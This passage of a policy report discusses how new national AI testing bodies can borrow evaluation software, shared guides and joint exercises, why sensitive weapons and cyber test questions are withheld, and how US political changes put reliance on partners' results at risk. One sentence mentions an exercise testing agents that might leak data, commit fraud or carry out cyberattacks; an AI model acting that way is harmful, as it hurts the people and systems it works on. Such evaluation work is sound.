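The testing software Inspect is free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes already use it, including the American one. Written guidance is also available. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the work of an international network of testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network completed its first shared guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), in July. The guide covers the kind of test a new institute would run first. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with light tests and to decide beforehand which results would change their next step. South Korea and Singapore belong to the network, but Switzerland,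 India and the United Arab Emirates, which also have national models, do not.

Joint exercises let inexperienced teams practise with experienced ones. In an exercise published in February 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages and produced 6,000 new translated prompts, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Testing in many languages is especially useful for national models, whose users often write in languages that most tests neglect. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a later exercise on agents that might leak data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The exercises aim to improve test methods, so a country that takes part still has to examine its own model.

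The most sensitive test material is harder to borrow. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold questions about weapons and cyberattacks, because publishing the questions could help attackers and contaminate later tests. A new institute may therefore receive the software and the guide but not the private biology questions. It would have to earn a partner's trust or spend months writing its own.

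Relying on a partner's results carries political risk. In June 2026, US senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI still published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that summer. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, and gave the centre's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A country that had planned to rely on American tests would now need another source.

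The UK institute's brief loss of access in September shows the same weakness. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might withhold models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol at the White House's request. An American official said that US agencies reviewed every new frontier model first. The administration dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

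Losing this access would make it harder for a government to tell when the frontier had reached a hazardous level, and would shorten its warning time. The government could still test a model it pays for. A ministry could also send that model to a foreign institute, though it might hesitate if the model was trained on police files or plans of the power network. A government needs at least a few testers of its own for such a model.
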